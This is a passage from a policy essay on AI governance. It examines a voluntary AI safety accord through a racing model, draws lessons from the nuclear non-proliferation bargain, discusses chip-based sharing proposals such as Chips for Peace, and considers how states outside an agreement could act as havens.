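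### What a voluntary accord leaves free

Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord contains no penalties and nothing about how fast companies develop AI.

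Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that such an accord would not slow the race. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their compute to use to make AI more capable. A company that finishes sooner has a better chance of leading the market, but it considers only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two share the loss.

Gan asks how much an extra month would have to reduce the danger before a company would accept the delay. The answer is

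3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month.

The 0.25% is the loss from waiting a month, multiplied by three because each company counts only a third of the danger. In the second term, 0.075 is the improvement in a company's odds from a month's head start, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the market prize's share of what the companies have at stake. Under a common rule, all three would slow down together and nobody's odds would change, so a 0.25% reduction would be enough.

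The table shows the results, with two of the takeoff periods worked out from Gan's formula.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All three race but must spend 25% of compute on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| One company almost stops | 35% at each rival | 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
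| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the second row, the companies respond to a stricter safety requirement by racing faster, because more safety work makes speed less dangerous. The requirement still lowers the risk, but by less than it would if they kept their old pace.

The third row is relevant to Anthropic, which, according to Faisal, delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. In Gan's model, a company that alone restrains itself far more than that achieves only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it applied to all three companies.

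Gan's conclusion about the accord follows largely from the model's assumptions. Audits in the model can't delay a release or drive away customers, though either effect could slow a real company down. Customers also bring in no revenue, so the companies in the second row can take all their compute away from them. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would choose 50%, and the figures are illustrative. The result is best read as a warning that safety audits leave the commercial reward for speed in place.

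In the model, the race would also end if every company published its findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private. Gan also notes that the findings would reach foreign rivals, so calming a domestic race this way could spread the technology abroad.

### The nuclear bargain

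Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, five states keep their nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members give up such weapons and accept inspections in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and to assistance in developing it.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, and nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But the treaty promises members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and a country can learn much of what it needs to build a bomb from that help. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, but a member could have received the same kind of reactor.

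In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether this was a general pattern, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire weapons, even after allowing for other influences such as wealth and military rivalry. The link was strongest for countries that faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help supplies trained people, materials and equipment, which make a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to succeed.

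Even if help triples a country's chance of starting a weapons programme, most recipients may never start one. Suppose the chance is 0.1% a year without help and 0.3% with it. Over 20 years, that adds up to about 2% and 6%. If 100 countries receive help, about six would start a programme instead of two, and the four extra programmes could matter a great deal.

Other researchers have disputed how general the effect is. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig studied sensitive help, such as weapon designs or plants for enriching uranium, and found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined technical assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency and found that only projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making fuel and handling it after use,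 were associated with weapons programmes.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. Miller argues that an energy programme gives a country more technical skill but also makes a secret weapons project easier to notice. It also makes sanctions more damaging, because the country's reactors may need foreign fuel and parts.

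These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann studied help from abroad, including small research reactors and training, while Miller studied programmes to generate electricity. A country may learn useful skills from such help and become dependent on suppliers through a power programme. All of these studies have two weaknesses. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change the result. A government that secretly wants a bomb also has a reason to ask for civilian help, so its ambition could explain both the help and the weapons programme.

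### What an AI bargain could share

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Under the proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to stop non-members from undermining these efforts. Control of the chip supply would give them leverage.

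The Secure Chips Agreement, described earlier, would likewise make access to the best chips depend on regulation at home. An international agency would promote access to AI and monitor safeguards. The proposal would introduce the controls in stages, starting with a register that gives each chip a unique number. Random audits and checks on each change of ownership would follow, and later chips could have security features built in.

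Supply is more concentrated for AI chips than for dual-use nuclear goods, which gives supporters of this plan one advantage over the founders of the nuclear system. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. But according to the same paper, the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, or if developers could train a large model across many separate sites.

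In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison also warned against copying nuclear arms control. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear development. Inspectors can count missiles, but much of the progress in AI consists of ideas and code. AI also changes too fast for negotiations that take years. Chip controls solve part of the inspection problem but don't address the speed of change. SALT I shows that even a countable weapon can change in ways that negotiators failed to limit.

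Leaders can share AI in several forms, which differ in how much capability they transfer and whether the leader can take it back.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient gains | Whether the leader can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | A complete model that it can copy and modify | No |
| Algorithms and training for researchers | The ability to build better models itself | No |
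| Chips | The ability to train and run models | Future deliveries only, unless the chips need renewed permits |
| Hosted access | Use of a model on the leader's servers | Yes, at once |
| Money, medicines and other products | Some of the benefits of AI but little of the capability | Future deliveries only |

Hosted access is the closest equivalent to selling electricity without selling the reactor, because the leader keeps the model, can refuse dangerous requests and can cut off a recipient that breaks the rules. A recipient can still use the answers to train its own model, and a hostile government could use the service for cyberattacks until someone noticed.

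Hosted access is safer for the leader because the leader can end it, but this also makes it worth less to the recipient. Suppose access is worth 10 units a year for ten years, but each year there is a 10% chance that the leader ends it for good. The recipient can then expect about 59 units instead of 100. A weaker open model that was reliably worth 6 units a year would give it slightly more, 60 units. The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone probably made the risk of losing access seem more real. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring an independent body to issue a finding before a cut-off, but the leader would then have to wait for the finding when it suspected misuse.

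Hosted access is therefore a better offer for countries that have no hope of building leading models than for the follower in a race. Brazil might gain cheap medical advice and better public services. China already has good models, and its main fear is that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, which access to American servers would not prevent. To reduce that fear, the United States would have to either share parameters, algorithms or large numbers of chips, which it couldn't fully take back, or accept limits on its own development. Mutual limits have the advantage that neither side has to hand over anything a third party could steal.

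### States outside the agreement

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. Outsiders can also spread the technology. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

An AI agreement that limited training runs would give some countries a reason to stay out, because they could attract companies that wanted to avoid the limits, much as tax havens attract profits. A host country would need land, electricity and chips. The United Arab Emirates has money and energy, and in May 2025 it and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At the earlier rate of 50 megawatts for 35,000 chips, a site that size could power about 3.5 million chips, enough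 for a hundred of the trillion-parameter training runs at once.

For now, a haven like that would depend on chips designed in the United States and made mostly in Taiwan. Members could refuse to supply chips to any country outside the agreement and require their own companies to follow the rules abroad. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, similarly banned trade in those chemicals with non-members. This gave other countries a reason to join, and every country eventually did. But good substitutes for the chemicals soon became available, so countries gave up much less by joining than they would by forgoing advanced AI.

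An outsider cut off from new chips still has those it already holds. If members' compute keeps doubling every six months, the outsider's compute relative to theirs falls to a sixteenth of its starting level in two years. But if members have stopped at a fixed limit, the outsider can catch up through better methods. Suppose it has enough chips for a run one tenth the size of the largest that members allow. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, the outsider reaches the members' level in 30 months, or in about 11 months at the 13-fold yearly rate. A strict limit on members would therefore need controls on where chips go before a haven had accumulated many of them.

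China's position matters most. If it joined, almost every maker of advanced chips would be in a member country, and a small state would have nowhere else to buy them in large numbers. If it stayed out, Huawei could eventually supply other non-members, although it currently makes too few chips to supply many of them. A chip club formed against China would also give Chinese chipmakers more customers, and each new customer would reduce the club's leverage over the next country that considered staying out.
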